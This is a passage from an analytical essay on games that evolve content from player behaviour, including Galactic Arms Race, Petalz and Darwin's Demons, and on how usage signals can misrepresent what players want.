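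If the variants do keep their power, more people will fire them and they will spread further. This makes the contest fairer, but everyone may end up with the same kind of gun. Players would usually prefer a choice of guns that can beat one another. Arms races in nature produce counters because a gazelle that escapes cheetahs leaves more young. In Galactic Arms Race, a gun that beats the popular gun produces more offspring only if players fire it a lot, so a good counter that its owner uses for a few seconds per fight will have very few.

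The server data do not show whether evolution kept the guns balanced. One player made 1,147 of the 9,038 kills of other players, or 13%, whereas the most successful killer of pirates made only 1.5% of the pirate kills. That looks unbalanced, but the player may have been very good, played for hundreds of hours or picked on beginners. A proper test would track how often each gun won fights between players of similar level, and whether a dominant gun's advantage shrank as its variants spread. The developers also made all evolved guns equally strong, which may have done more for balance than evolution did.

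### Looks or power

Designers often disagree about whether players choose weapons for their appearance or their effectiveness. Hastings and colleagues suggest that a game like theirs does not need an answer, because it makes more guns like the ones players fire, whether players prefer them for their beauty or their power. In their view, cgNEAT can "potentially transcend tricky philosophical design questions".

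A designer can respond to players' choices of guns without knowing why players made them. But the shot counts that guide evolution don't show the reasons, because a player who loves a gun's colors and one who wants to survive can fire it the same number of times.

Combat also pushes players toward effective guns. A player who fires a beautiful but useless gun will lose fights, and after a few deaths she will probably switch to something effective even if she likes it less. The game would then breed effective guns from the choices of players who would rather have had beautiful ones. Docprof reported a similar problem in *Capsule Review*, finding that most of the guns had very pretty effects but were not useful in combat. The reviewer stopped switching weapons and gave up after half an hour. Under the fitness rule, whichever gun the reviewer kept firing would have counted as a strong favorite.

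Color offers a way to test whether players chose guns partly for their looks. The network computes a particle's color separately from its velocity, so color doesn't affect where a gun's shots go. The developers could have compared the colors in their archive of 5,209 heavily fired guns with those of newly generated random ones. If purple were much more common among the popular guns, that would suggest players liked purple. But color and movement share parts of the same network, so purple might have spread only because a very effective gun happened to be purple. A more reliable test would be to offer players copies of one gun in different colors and see which they kept.

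### The commercial version

The studio Evolutionary Games later sold a version of Galactic Arms Race. According to a review by Dad's Gaming Addiction, it cost $4.99 in January 2013, while its developers were seeking votes to get it onto Steam. The reviewer, who had received a free copy from Hastings, gave the game eight out of ten and named weapon evolution as one of its most interesting features. The game reached Steam on June 5, 2014.

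Other players were less impressed. Mento, in *Mento's May Madness More*, called it "an interesting little tech demo" built around a university's software and could not make much sense of the weapons, but admitted that it was addictive, as games full of loot and numbers tend to be. SteamDB, a site that tracks Steam games, lists 40 positive reviews and 46 negative ones. It recorded a peak of 237 simultaneous players in March 2017 and showed no one playing in October 2025.

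This reception is weak evidence about cgNEAT, because people who disliked the missions or the upgrade system gave the whole game a bad review, and there is no version with ordinary guns for comparison. But Docprof's complaint is about the evolved guns, and so is that of a Steam reviewer, who found less variety than in other games with randomly generated weapons. A small archive of the most successful guns, chosen by the developers for a paper, will look more varied and useful than what a newcomer finds in the first half hour.

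The commercial version also changed how to interpret players' behavior. According to MobyGames, players could reverse the "polarity" of a gun that fired the wrong way, so they could keep and breed from some guns they would once have thrown away. They could also break unwanted guns down into fuel for a warhead launcher, which gave them another reason to collect guns they didn't want to fire.

One Steam user complained that the game was almost identical to the free version from about four years earlier and that the official servers were gone. If the servers were gone, players could share weapons only on servers they ran themselves, and most buyers were probably breeding from the three guns in their own ships. Nobody seems to have published weapon records from these games.

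## Petalz: selection through breeding, display and sale

Players of Galactic Arms Race had reasons to fire guns they found ugly, since an ugly gun could still win a fight. Flowers in Petalz are not used in combat, so a player has little to gain from one she dislikes. *Infinite Art Gallery*, a paper on a game of evolved artwork, distinguishes games in which evolved content enhances play that already has a goal from games in which exploring the content is the purpose. Petalz is the second kind, which removes much of the doubt about whether players chose for looks or for power.

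*Combining Search-Based Procedural Content Generation and Social Gaming* (Risi, Lehman and colleagues, 2012) introduced Petalz, a Facebook game, and *Petalz* (Risi, Lehman and colleagues, 2015) described it more fully. Players breed flowers in pots on their own balconies and show them to visitors, who can water them or click "like". Players earn virtual coins by growing new flowers and spend the coins on pots, backgrounds and flowers that other players have bred.

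### How a circle becomes a flower

The software starts with a circle and uses a CPPN to bend its edge. For each angle θ around the circle, the network returns a radius, r_max, which sets how far the flower extends in that direction. The software then runs the same network for every point between the center and that edge to get the point's color.

Left like this, the result would be a colored blob. To get petals, the developers give the network sin(Pθ) instead of θ, with P set to 6. This value goes through the same cycle six times on the way around the circle, so any outline or coloring the network computes from it repeats six times too. The full list of inputs and outputs is

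(sin(6θ), r, L, constant) → (red, green, blue, r_max)

where r is the distance from the center and L is the layer, explained below. If the network computes r_max = 1 + 0.5·sin(6θ), the radius swings between 0.5 and 1.5 six times and the flower has six petals. If a mutation changes the 0.5 to 0.8, the petals get longer and the gaps between them deeper. A network that squares the sine, as in r_max = 0.5 + sin²(6θ), produces twelve petals, because squaring turns each trough into another peak.

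Real flowers usually have inner and outer parts, so the software draws each flower in several layers, with smaller layers on top of larger ones, and gives the network a different L for each. For example, if r_max = 1 + 0.5·L·sin(6θ), the petals in a layer with L = 1 are twice as pronounced as those in a layer with L = 0.5. The layers differ but look like they belong together because the same network draws them all.

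Risi and colleagues chose six because it gave the most attractive flowers at the size the game displays them. It also lets the software draw a quarter of each flower and copy it to the other three, which an odd number would prevent. Real flowers often have two, three or five petals. With this setting, nearly everything a player breeds looks like a flower, but she cannot breed a five-petaled buttercup.

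### Breeding without a fitness score

When a player hovers over a flower, a menu opens. She can pollinate the flower, which mutates its network, or cross-pollinate it with another, which combines the two networks. She can also clone it. Each action produces up to five seedlings, miniatures of the adult flowers. She plants the ones she wants and waits up to several minutes for them to grow.

In Petalz, a flower reproduces when a player chooses to pollinate it or cross it with another. The software doesn't compute fitness, estimate how much players like a flower, or pick parents by chance. *Neuroevolution in Games*, a survey by Risi and Togelius (2014), contrasts this with Galactic Arms Race, which sets a weapon's fitness from how often players fire it. Choosing a parent from a menu is an explicit rating, just as clicking on a biomorph is, but it doesn't interrupt the game because breeding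 is the main activity.

A Petalz player chooses from at most five seedlings at each step, whereas Picbreeder shows 15 images per generation, according to *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). If the appeal of siblings follows a bell curve and a user always picks the best, the best of 15 is on average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean and the best of five about 1.2. A Petalz player would therefore need roughly three generations to make as much progress as a Picbreeder user makes in two. But comparing five seedlings is less work, and the player can do other things while they grow.

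Researchers can still work out a flower's fitness afterwards, as biologists do when they count an animal's surviving young. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) uses a similar measure for Picbreeder images, based on the descendants that users went on to publish. Such a count reflects both how much people liked an image and how easily they could breed something interesting from it. In Petalz, fitness measured this way only records how much a flower has reproduced, whereas in Galactic Arms Race a weapon's fitness helps determine whether it reproduces.

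This matters for players with unusual tastes. Most of the guns a player finds on a Galactic Arms Race server come from other players' favorites. A Petalz player who likes small brown flowers can breed only those for a year, whatever other players think of them.

### How a lineage reaches other players

Display, sharing and sale determine which flower lineages leave the garden of the player who bred them. A player can show a flower on her balcony, post it to a friend's Facebook wall, or sell its seeds on a marketplace open to everyone. The buyer can breed from the seeds and start a branch of her own. Each flower's menu also names the four people who contributed most to its ancestry, and the player can visit their balconies.

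A visitor who admires a displayed flower still needs its seeds to breed it. Likes, the game's explicit ratings, therefore affect evolution only by changing which flowers people see. They matter mainly because marketplace shoppers can sort flowers by likes, so a flower with a few likes can be seen first, sell more and gain further likes.

The marketplace rules also affect which flowers spread:

- **Price.** The seller asks for anything from 10 to 9,999 coins.
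- **Fee.** She pays 10% of the asking price to list the flower.
- **Time.** A listing lasts for at most six days.

Players set their own prices, so a lineage can spread because its owner sells it cheaply. If a player lists her best flower at 9,999 coins, hardly anyone will buy it, and it will have few if any descendants outside her balcony. A duller flower at 10 coins may end up on a dozen balconies.

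Risi and colleagues introduced the fee to discourage players from flooding the market with poor flowers. A player who asks 200 coins pays 20 to list the flower. If the chance of a sale is s, she can expect to gain 200s − 20 coins, which is positive only when s is above 10%. The same threshold applies at every price. This assumes that she loses nothing by giving up the seeds, which is reasonable because she can clone the flower first. The fee therefore makes the seller a judge too, because she has to predict what other people will buy. She may never list a strange flower that she loves because she doubts anyone else will want it.

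The six-day limit keeps old flowers from crowding out new ones, but it also limits a flower's audience to the people who shop that week. If nobody buys it, the seller must pay again. Starter flowers, which the developers evolved in advance, have a permanent section, so the developers' own choices always remain available, as with the spawning pool in Galactic Arms Race.

A player who buys a flower gives up coins she could have spent on a new pot, so a purchase is better evidence of preference than firing a gun the player already has. But Risi and colleagues point out that she may buy a flower for its potential as a parent rather than because she finds it pleasing. Sales records alone don't show which reason applied, though a record of what she displayed and bred afterwards would help.

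### Four months with 22 players

Risi and colleagues tested the marketplace for four months with 22 players, five of whom were the researchers themselves.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Flowers bred | 3,703 |
| Most flowers bred by one player | 1,206 |
| Marketplace listings | 826 |
| Marketplace sales | 241 |
| Average price | 217 coins listed, 164 sold |
| Average likes | 0.36 listed, 0.64 sold |
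| Average generation of flowers on balconies | 103 |
| Highest generation | 288 |
| Average number of players who contributed to a balcony flower | 7.3 |
| Balcony flowers descended from other players' flowers | 73% |

The average flower on a balcony was 103 generations from the flowers that seeded the game, far past Takagi's limit of 10 or 20 for one person. An average of 7.3 people contributed to each flower, which works out to about 14 generations per person, within that limit. Contributions were probably very unequal, but the calculation shows how a group can keep breeding flowers far beyond the point where an individual gives up.

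Buyers used the flowers they bought as starting points for breeding. On average, nearly seven generations separated a flower on a balcony from its ancestor on the marketplace. Although players could have ignored the marketplace or bred only from the starter flowers, 73% of the flowers on display came from other players' work. This is good evidence that people will build on strangers' or colleagues' flowers when the game makes it easy.

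The evidence is weaker for Risi and colleagues' suggestion that the marketplace led to better flowers, because they had no group that played without a marketplace. A new player's main alternative to buying was a starter flower, so she might have preferred a flower bred for dozens more generations even if the market was poor at picking out the better ones. They also do not report how many separate lineages the balcony flowers came from. If most of them descended from one popular flower, the figures for shared ancestry and for contributors would both be high, but the balconies might still look much alike.

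The figures on likes have a similar problem. Flowers on balconies averaged 0.5 likes, compared with 0.04 for all flowers. Risi and colleagues infer from this that people tend to display the more appealing ones. They probably do, but visitors give likes to flowers they see on balconies, so a flower kept in storage had much less chance of getting a like, however appealing it was.

Risi and colleagues also conclude that attractive flowers sold better, because sold flowers averaged 0.64 likes and listed flowers 0.36. But an average of 0.36 across 826 listings comes to about 297 likes, while the average of 0.04 across all 3,703 flowers, which should include the listed ones, comes to only about 148. The most likely explanation is that sellers listed popular flowers several times and the average counted them each time. A few favorites could then account for much of the gap between sold and listed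 flowers. Some of the likes may also have come after the sale, since the researchers collected the data at the end of the test.

They also found that cheaper flowers sold better. Unsold listings averaged about 239 coins, against 164 for sold ones. But one player made 71 of the 241 purchases. If that player paid 50 coins on average, everyone else paid an average of about 212, almost the same as the average asking price of 217. In a group this small, one player's habits could produce the difference without a general preference for cheaper flowers.

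The same goes for breeding, since one player bred about a third of all the flowers. None of the highest or lowest figures came from the researchers, but the averages include all five of them, who made up nearly a quarter of the players and knew what the game was meant to demonstrate.

Unlike Galactic Arms Race, Petalz does not cap the influence of heavy players, and it may not need to. The player with 1,206 flowers could fill her own balcony with them, but they affected other players' gardens only if someone chose to buy them. Playing more does earn a player coins and more flowers to sell. The most successful seller made 36 of the 241 sales, or 15%.

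The test therefore supports only the claim that a small group of willing players will breed long lineages, trade them and continue one another's work without a fitness function. It doesn't show whether thousands of strangers would do the same. By the time of the 2015 paper, Petalz had more than 1,900 registered users and 38,646 unique flowers, or about 20 flowers per user. The average in the test was 155, so most people who signed up probably bred a few flowers and left.

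Risi and colleagues do not report sales, likes or generations for this larger group, which would have tested the marketplace better. *Interactive Neuroevolution*, a chapter of a 2025 textbook that Risi co-wrote, repeats that cheaper and prettier flowers sold better and takes this to show the economic value of evolved artifacts. The evidence is still 241 sales among 22 people, in a currency that players earned by playing.

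Purchases with real money would be more convincing evidence that players value the flowers. The developers connected Petalz to Shapeways, a 3D-printing service, so that players could order a solid copy of a flower. The software smooths away parts too thin to print, curves the petals upward, thins their edges and adds a green base. Players had ordered 24 prints by 2015, but Risi and colleagues say that most of the buyers were themselves and people they worked with. The orders show that the printing works, but they are little evidence of what people would pay.

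### Sorting flowers into 80 species

After adding the marketplace, the developers concluded that players needed some measure of progress to keep them playing. Games such as Pokémon give players a list of creatures to collect, but a game that generates its own flowers has no such list. In 2014, Risi, Lehman and colleagues described a way to make one in *Automatically Categorizing Procedurally Generated Content for Collecting Games*.

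Petalz sorts flowers into species with a self-organizing map, an algorithm that arranges examples on a grid so that similar ones end up close together. The grid has 5 rows of 16 nodes, and each of the 80 nodes is a species. The map was trained on 2,000 varied flowers that players had already bred. The software shrinks each flower to a black-and-white image of 50 by 50 pixels and keeps only one quarter of it, because the flowers are symmetrical. Each flower is then a list of 25 × 25 = 625 numbers, and each node holds a list of the same length.

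During training, the software takes one flower x at a time and finds the node whose numbers are closest to it. It then moves that node, and to a lesser extent its neighbors, toward the flower. Each node's list w changes by the rule

w → w + h(x − w), where h = α·e^(−D²/2σ²)

Here D is the node's distance on the grid from the closest node, α is the learning rate and σ sets how far the effect spreads. Suppose α is 0.5, σ is 2 and one of the flower's pixels has the value 1. If the closest node has 0.2 for that pixel, its new value is 0.6. A node two steps away that also has 0.2 moves to about 0.44. Both α and σ shrink as training goes on, so the early flowers set the map's overall layout and the later ones adjust its details.

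After training, the game assigns each new flower to the species of its closest node. When a player discovers a species, she sees a chart with her flower highlighted. The chart also shows a rough picture of each species she has not found, drawn from the numbers in that species' node.

Risi and colleagues also tried sorting by genes. They measured how much each flower's network differed from each of the 2,000 training networks, based on the number of genes found in only one of the two and the average difference in the weights of the genes they shared. Some of the resulting species made sense, but others grouped flowers that looked nothing alike, because a small genetic change can transform a flower's appearance. Sorting by shape gave groups with a clear family resemblance. They judged this by eye and did not ask players to sort the flowers. Still, the difference is clear in the examples they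 show, and a player who can't see why two flowers belong together will not care about the chart.

Sorting by shape has a drawback that the paper doesn't discuss. Converting the images to black and white discards their colors, so a player who spends an evening turning a dull gray flower deep blue without changing its outline gets no credit for it on the chart.

### Does the chart widen the search?

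Risi and colleagues justify the chart by arguing that without it, a player has "little purpose beyond indulging their own aesthetic preferences". This is a fair worry for a game meant to entertain people for as long as possible, and they note that many players enjoy having explicit goals. But if players' tastes are meant to guide evolution, players should be indulging those preferences.

The best argument for the chart is that taste can be narrow. A player who likes spiky red flowers may breed them until she is bored. The chart gives her a reason to try a round one, and she may discover that she likes it. She still chooses which flower to make next, because any species she lacks will do.

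How well this works depends on how much of the chart she has filled. If each new flower were equally likely to belong to any of the 80 species, she would need about 55 flowers to find the first 40 species, but about 147 to find the last three. Early on, almost anything unusual counts as a discovery, so the chart rewards variety. Near the end, she is looking for particular shapes specified by the designers' map. Breeding finds new species more slowly, because children resemble their parents, but the pattern is the same. The average registered user, with about 20 flowers, would have found at most about 18 species and would not have reached that last stage.

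Searching for a particular shape may also be a poor way to find it. Woolley and Stanley took pictures that Picbreeder users had discovered, including a skull and a butterfly, and set them as targets for the same evolutionary algorithm without human selection. The algorithm could not find them again, according to *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012). The ancestors of a skull need not look like skulls, so a search that keeps only the most skull-like candidates can discard the ones it needs. A Petalz player is less likely to get stuck, since she can change her mind, cross two flowers or buy seeds from somebody else. But if she always plants the seedling closest to the picture on the chart, she is searching in much the same way as the algorithm.

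The chart also cannot extend the search beyond what players had already found. Its 80 species come from 2,000 existing flowers, and the game assigns every later flower to the nearest species. A player who breeds a flower unlike any of those 2,000 gets no credit if she already has the species it is assigned to. The chart can therefore make one player's garden more varied while adding little variety to the game as a whole. Retraining the map occasionally on new flowers would partly solve this, although players might object if their completed charts then had gaps.

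Collecting species also changes what a purchase means. Risi and colleagues expect flowers from species that are hard to discover to become more valuable to players. A collector might pay 500 coins for a flower she finds ugly because of its place on the chart. Besides the goal of finding all 80 species, the researchers mention collecting ten flowers of one species as a possible goal, which would encourage players to breed more of the same.

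Neither paper compares what players bred before and after the chart appeared, so it's unclear which of these effects was stronger. The developers could have tested this by giving the chart to half of the new players and comparing how varied the two groups' flowers were, including in color. They could also have checked what players did with flowers that had filled a space on the chart. If players displayed these flowers and kept breeding from them, the chart was helping them discover flowers they liked, whereas if they put most of them straight into storage, the chart was getting them to breed flowers just to fill it.

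## Other games that select by what players do

### Scoring abilities by use

Galactic Arms Race treats the gun a player fires most as the gun she likes. In *In Search of Patterns*, Pantaleev (2012) describes a text-based role-playing game that evolves its characters' abilities. He assumes only that players will use whichever ability works best at that moment, whether or not they like it.

In most role-playing games a character's class, such as fighter or healer, decides which abilities it can have. Pantaleev wanted to find useful combinations that the traditional classes leave out. In his game every ability has one benefit and one drawback, each described by four values: which of a character's parameters it changes, by how much, for how long, and whether the target must be a friend or an enemy. An ability might raise a friend's armor for 30 game ticks while slowing the same friend's magic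 regeneration for 20. The software compares the worth of the two effects and adjusts the amounts so that players cannot get a large benefit without a significant drawback.

Two opposing players each control four characters with four abilities apiece, so at most 32 abilities can be parents. After every battle the software chooses parents by roulette selection, weighted by how often players have used each ability. It mixes the parents' eight values and occasionally mutates one. The players then look over the new abilities and swap in any they want. As in Galactic Arms Race, the starting abilities that imitate familiar types cannot reproduce.

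A character can use one ability every ten ticks, so every use takes the same amount of its time. This avoids the problem of guns that need more shots than others. But counting uses is still biased against abilities that sacrifice their user. Pantaleev's testers noticed that a character's effects continue after it collapses, and some began to sacrifice characters on purpose. In the extreme case, an ability gives a long-lasting benefit and reduces its user's health to zero. A character can use that ability only once per battle, but in a battle of 100 ticks it could use an ordinary healing ability ten times. The healing ability would then get ten times the score, even if the sacrifice wins the fight.

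Four people played six games of about 14 battles each. They discovered the sacrifices and also a way to counter them. A character's effects vanish when its magic points reach zero, so players were eager to get abilities that drained the enemy's magic regeneration. They could pick a counter like this from the list of new abilities, whatever its parents' scores.

This makes it hard to tell how much the scores contributed. Four attentive players might have found the same tricks among randomly generated abilities, because the tricks come from the rules about collapse and magic points. Pantaleev calls the results preliminary and does not count how often each pattern occurred. Early on, a strategy of attacking the enemy's health regeneration beat many others, so he changed the balancing function. Selection by use would have bred more of those abilities, since players had good reason to use them.

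### Enemies that evolve against the player

In Darwin's Demons, a shooter modeled on Space Invaders, evolution acts on the things players are trying to destroy. Each wave of aliens is a generation, and each alien has a genome that controls its looks, movement and weapons. Professor Polymorphic's *Video Games and STEM Education* describes three scores that set an alien's chance of mating:

- **Aggression** rises as the alien moves down the screen, with a bonus for getting past the player.
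- **Accuracy** depends on how often it shoots at the player and how close the shots come.
- **Lifetime** is how long it lasts.

A player selects aliens mainly by failing to shoot them, so the signal measures difficulty. She can throw away a gun she dislikes, but she has to beat an alien to get rid of it. A type of alien that kills her every time will therefore have many descendants, even if she hates it.

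According to Robison, the developers wanted to know whether evolution made the game harder and whether it made the game more compelling. Their conference paper supports the claim that it made the game harder. It also reports that the aliens evolved differently when the developers changed the fitness function or when players chose different ships and weapons. None of these results measures enjoyment, and the evidence on that is anecdotal. For example, *Darwin's demons* (Hegg, 2016) describes a son who argued for a later bedtime so that he could play "just one more generation".

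Studies of other games suggest that difficulty is a poor measure of enjoyment. In *Illuminating the Space of Enemies Through MAP-Elites* (2022), 96 people played levels with easy, medium or hard enemies that an algorithm had evolved, and 75 of them answered all the questions afterwards. Players enjoyed most levels regardless of difficulty. But they had no trouble defeating the enemies in 80 of the 124 levels, so the study provides little evidence about enemies that overwhelm people.

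How hard a game is for a particular player seems to matter more. *Colwell's Castle Defence* (2018) tested a game that became easier for weak players and harder for strong ones. Average enjoyment rose from 5.8 to 8 out of 10 among the weak players and from 5.9 to 8.3 among the strong. The strong players also spent less time on the version they enjoyed more, because they lost sooner. Darwin's Demons only gets harder, so a beginner who is already losing will face aliens bred from the ones that beat her.

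A few players found a way around this in a high-score contest that the studio held before the release. Most people lasted four or five minutes, but these few lasted more than thirty. Robison explains that they shot the most aggressive and accurate aliens first and left the feeblest alive. If a player shoots a dangerous alien after three seconds and leaves a harmless one for a minute, the harmless one lives 20 times as long. The developers had used lifetime to measure how hard an alien was to kill, but the feeble ones survived because nobody was trying to kill them. After several generations, the players had bred what Robison calls "space cows", which never fired and hovered in a corner.

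These players understood the system and steered it deliberately, as a Galactic Arms Race player does when she fires a gun into empty space to get more guns like it. But their goal was a high score, which could win them the chance to design a ship. Terence Soule, who led the project with Robison, told Ronson in *How Evolution Can Make Video Game Minions Into Big Bads* that the result was a boring game. If he was right, the dullest version of Darwin's Demons produced the longest sessions, at least six times the usual length. A developer who judged the aliens by minutes played would have kept the domesticated ones. The studio changed the fitness functions instead, and Soule said he wanted domestication to help players survive longer, but not indefinitely.

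A rule that nobody thought of as selection can also outweigh the fitness function. Game Developer's *The Blind Game Designer* describes Darwin's Nightmare, a mobile shooter that scored enemies by how close their bullets came to the player. At first, only enemies that reached the bottom of the screen could become parents, so the enemies evolved to rush off the screen instead of attacking. The developer then let dead enemies breed too, which gave an advantage to those that died early. The problem went away only when every enemy joined the mating pool as soon as it appeared.

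### Asking some players in order to read the rest

The developers of all these games decided in advance what a signal meant. Pedersen, Togelius and Yannakakis, at the IT University of Copenhagen, tried to learn the meaning from players instead. For *Modeling Player Experience in Super Mario Bros*, they had people play a clone of the Nintendo game online. The levels differed in the number, width and spacing of the gaps Mario had to jump, and in whether he had to turn around partway. After each pair of levels, players reported which had been more fun, or answered "both equally" or "neither". They answered the same question about challenge, frustration and other feelings. The software also recorded what they did as they played, including how long they ran, what they collected and how they died.

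From the data on 120 players, the researchers trained a single artificial neuron to predict the answers. The neuron multiplies each recorded number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score. For example, a model of fun might use only two numbers, each scaled between 0 and 1: time spent running, with a weight of 2, and turtle shells kicked, with a weight of 1. If a player scores 0.6 and 0.2 on level A and 0.3 and 0.5 on level B, the totals are 1.4 and 1.1, so the model predicts that she found A more fun. If she preferred B, the prediction is wrong. An evolutionary algorithm searches for the weights that correctly predict the answers of as many players as possible.

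In *Modeling player experience for content creation*, Pedersen, Togelius and Yannakakis (2010) replaced the single neuron with larger networks. In *Towards Automatic Personalized Content Generation for Platform Games*, Shaker, Yannakakis and Togelius (2010) did the same with 327 players. The table gives the share of preferences each model predicted correctly. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

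| Model | Fun | Challenge | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedersen and colleagues, single neuron | 69% | 78% | 89% |
| Pedersen and colleagues (2010), larger networks | 74% | 79% | 91% |
| Shaker and colleagues, single neuron | 64% | 70% | 85% |
| Shaker and colleagues, larger networks | 70% | 75% | 89% |

Fun was the hardest to predict in every case, and even the best model got about a quarter of the choices wrong. Accuracy was lower with the larger set of players, so the earlier figures were probably a little optimistic. Shaker and colleagues also left out pairs that players had rated equal, which removed 196 of the 654 pairs from the analysis of fun. The 70% therefore applies only to pairs where the player had a preference.

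In the data from 327 players, taking longer to finish a level was correlated with more fun, but also with more frustration and less challenge. A game that treated time spent on a level as a sign that players liked it would therefore also reward frustrating levels.

Shaker and colleagues then used the model to make new levels. After a player finishes a level, the software keeps her recorded behavior fixed, tries about 12,000 combinations of the four level settings, and builds the next level from the one with the highest predicted fun. It doesn't need evolution because there are few enough combinations to try them all.

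Most of their tests could only show that the search worked. Two computer-controlled players got levels with higher predicted fun than random levels, but the model that made the prediction had also chosen the levels. In the only test of actual enjoyment, ten people each compared a random level with the first level adapted to them, and six preferred the adapted one. If all ten had chosen at random, six or more would have picked the adapted level 38% of the time, so this is almost no evidence that adaptation made the levels more fun.

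The method is still a good idea, and the developers of Galactic Arms Race could have used it. They could have asked a few hundred players to compare pairs of guns, found which records best predicted the answers, and used those records to set fitness for everyone. They might have found that how long a player keeps a gun predicts her answers better than how much she fires it. The questions would have interrupted only those few hundred people.

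### Fitting content to one person

A developer can also avoid guessing about enjoyment. In *Fast Game Content Adaptation Through Bayesian-based Player Modelling*, González-Duque, Palm and Risi (2021) predicted only how long a player would take. One of their test games was Sudoku, with a target of 180 seconds per puzzle. The system starts by assuming that a puzzle with 80 of its 81 squares filled in takes three seconds and one with 17 takes ten minutes. After each puzzle, it updates its estimates for that player, including those for puzzles she has not seen, and picks one likely to take her close to the target time. It squares the difference from the target, so a time of 240 seconds counts as 36 times worse than one of 170.

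The system reliably reached its target in fewer than five Sudoku puzzles and, in a simple dungeon game, in fewer than 15 levels. González-Duque and colleagues point out that earlier work had tuned games such as *Flappy Bird* to maximize how long people chose to play, whereas their method lets a designer set a game's difficulty, even if that makes it uncomfortable to play. The designer still has to decide what difficulty is good for players. The method also assumes that players do not improve, and it cannot tell whether someone took a long time because the puzzle was hard or because a phone call interrupted them.

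Newer systems can write content as well as select it. *Adaptive Virtual Reality Museum* (Damouni, Tanus and Unkelos-Shpigel, 2026) applies the same kind of loop to a museum visit rather than a game. A headset tracks each visitor's head, gaze and walking speed. Steady looking and slow walking make up three quarters of an engagement score, and the rest depends on whether the visitor has looked at a text for more than two seconds. GPT-4o, a language model, then writes the exhibit's description, which is detailed and scholarly for a highly engaged visitor and a few short bullet points for one who seems to have lost interest.

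Eight people used this version and eight saw fixed descriptions of medium length. The adaptive group stayed for an average of 889 seconds, compared with 451, and was shown about twice as many words. They also reported more motivation to read, a stronger sense of being there and more interest in visiting the real museum, but none of these differences was statistically significant. With groups of eight, the study could easily have missed a real improvement. The behavioral results are less impressive than they look because the software gave engaged visitors longer texts, which take more time to read. Reading them also means standing still and looking at a panel, which raises the engagement score and brings more long texts.

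The table compares these signals with the two from the main cases.

| What the player does | What the designers take it to mean | Most likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Fires a gun (Galactic Arms Race) | She likes it | It wins fights, or it needs constant firing to work |
| Buys a flower's seeds (Petalz) | She finds it attractive | It was cheap, or she wants it for breeding or to complete a collection |
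| Uses an ability (Pantaleev's game) | It is the most effective choice | It suits a common situation, while a decisive ability gets one use per battle |
| Leaves an alien alive (Darwin's Demons) | It is a strong opponent | She spared it because it was harmless |
| Takes a long time over a level (Mario clone) | She is having fun | She is stuck and frustrated |
| Finishes a puzzle slowly (adaptive Sudoku) | It is hard for her | Something interrupted her |
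| Stands still and looks at a text (virtual museum) | She wants more detail | The text is long, or she is confused by it |

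## What usage reveals about what players want

All of these signals can mislead a designer, but so can asking players what they like. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which people show through their choices, from stated preferences, which they report when asked. A developer who evolves content from usage relies on revealed preferences, and there are good reasons to do so.

### The case for trusting what players do

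Usage signals take none of the player's attention, because a player who fires a gun shows what she likes without learning a tool or leaving the fight. Hastings and colleagues compare this approach with two other ways of adding new content to a game. Tools that let players build their own content require design skill and may pull players out of the game's fiction. Random generation takes no account of what players like.

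Usage also covers everyone who plays, including people who play for an hour and never come back. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, point out that surveys yield orders of magnitude less data than online platforms collect by observation. If all 1,007 account holders on the Galactic Arms Race server had answered 20 questions each, the developers would have had about 20,000 answers, compared with nearly 24 million shots. In practice most players would have skipped the questions, and those who answered would probably have been keener on the game than the rest.

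People also have tastes they can't describe. For *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, Xie and Qi (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of Chinese social media apps. All of them found their feeds repetitive, but nine could not say what they wanted instead. "I can't search for a hobby I haven't heard of," one explained. Another had not noticed pausing on travel posts until the researchers' software showed them. Similarly, hardly anyone would have asked the developers of Galactic Arms Race for a tunnelmaker, but players who found one could tell whether they wanted to keep it.

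Xie and Qi tested their software on 28 people. Those who could click on suggested directions explored an average of 7.4 categories of content, compared with 4.1 for those who had to start a typed chat. This is evidence that people find it easier to recognize what they like than to describe it. But clicking a suggestion is an explicit rating, so the result doesn't show that behavior reveals preferences better than every kind of question does.

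The best argument for usage as evidence of what players want is that some choices make them give something up. A player can give every gun five stars in a questionnaire, but a pilot with three full weapon slots has to drop one gun to take another. If she has looked at a hundred guns and still carries one from her first week, she has preferred it to nearly all of them.

There is also direct evidence that people tend to choose what they say they like, although other things affect their choices too. In *The Ranking Effect* (2025), 585 people listed topics and Reddit forums they liked, then chose posts from a feed of popular ones. Interest in a post's topic raised the odds of choosing it by 40%, and interest in its forum raised them by 110%. These increases would raise a 10% chance of choosing a post to about 13% and 19%, respectively. The figure for forums is uncertain because only 124 participants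 came across a forum they had listed.

### What a count leaves out

*Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) describes a television recommender built only from records of what people watched. It reports that these records differ from ratings in ways that affect the mathematics. A viewer who has never watched a show may dislike it, but she may also not know it exists or be out when it airs. A viewer who did watch it may have left the television on the same channel after an earlier show, or fallen asleep.

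Frequency is also a poor measure of how much someone likes something. Hu and colleagues give the example of a viewer who watches her favorite movie once and a series she quite likes every week. They argue that the number of viewings should instead measure how certain it is that she likes the show at all.

Their method therefore turns each record into two numbers. If r is the number of times a viewer has watched a show in full, then

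- her preference p is 1 if r is greater than 0, and 0 otherwise
- the confidence c in that preference is 1 + 40r

A show she has never watched gets a confidence c of 1, one she watched 70% of gets 29, and one she watched twice gets 81. The software then chooses predictions that minimize the total of c × (p − prediction)², plus an extra term that keeps the model simple. A wrong prediction about the show she watched twice adds 81 times as much to that total as an equally wrong one about a show she never watched, though the unwatched show still counts as slight evidence of dislike.

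In Galactic Arms Race, by contrast, a gun with a fitness of 800 has eight times as many children as one with a fitness of 100, so more firing counts as more liking. A developer who followed Hu and colleagues could let fitness level off after, say, ten minutes of total firing, which is clearly too long for the player to have picked the gun by accident. A shield gun that had reached ten minutes over a month would then have as good a chance of reproducing as a favorite with ten hours. But the software would no longer distinguish a gun the player loves from one she merely uses.

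Game developers have one advantage over Hu and colleagues, who had no negative feedback, because they can see what players reject. A player who fires a gun for an hour and then discards it has judged it. A player who looks at a gun's preview and flies on has judged it too, though less certainly. In either case, she may only have thought the gun worse than the three excellent ones she kept.

### Players can only choose what they see

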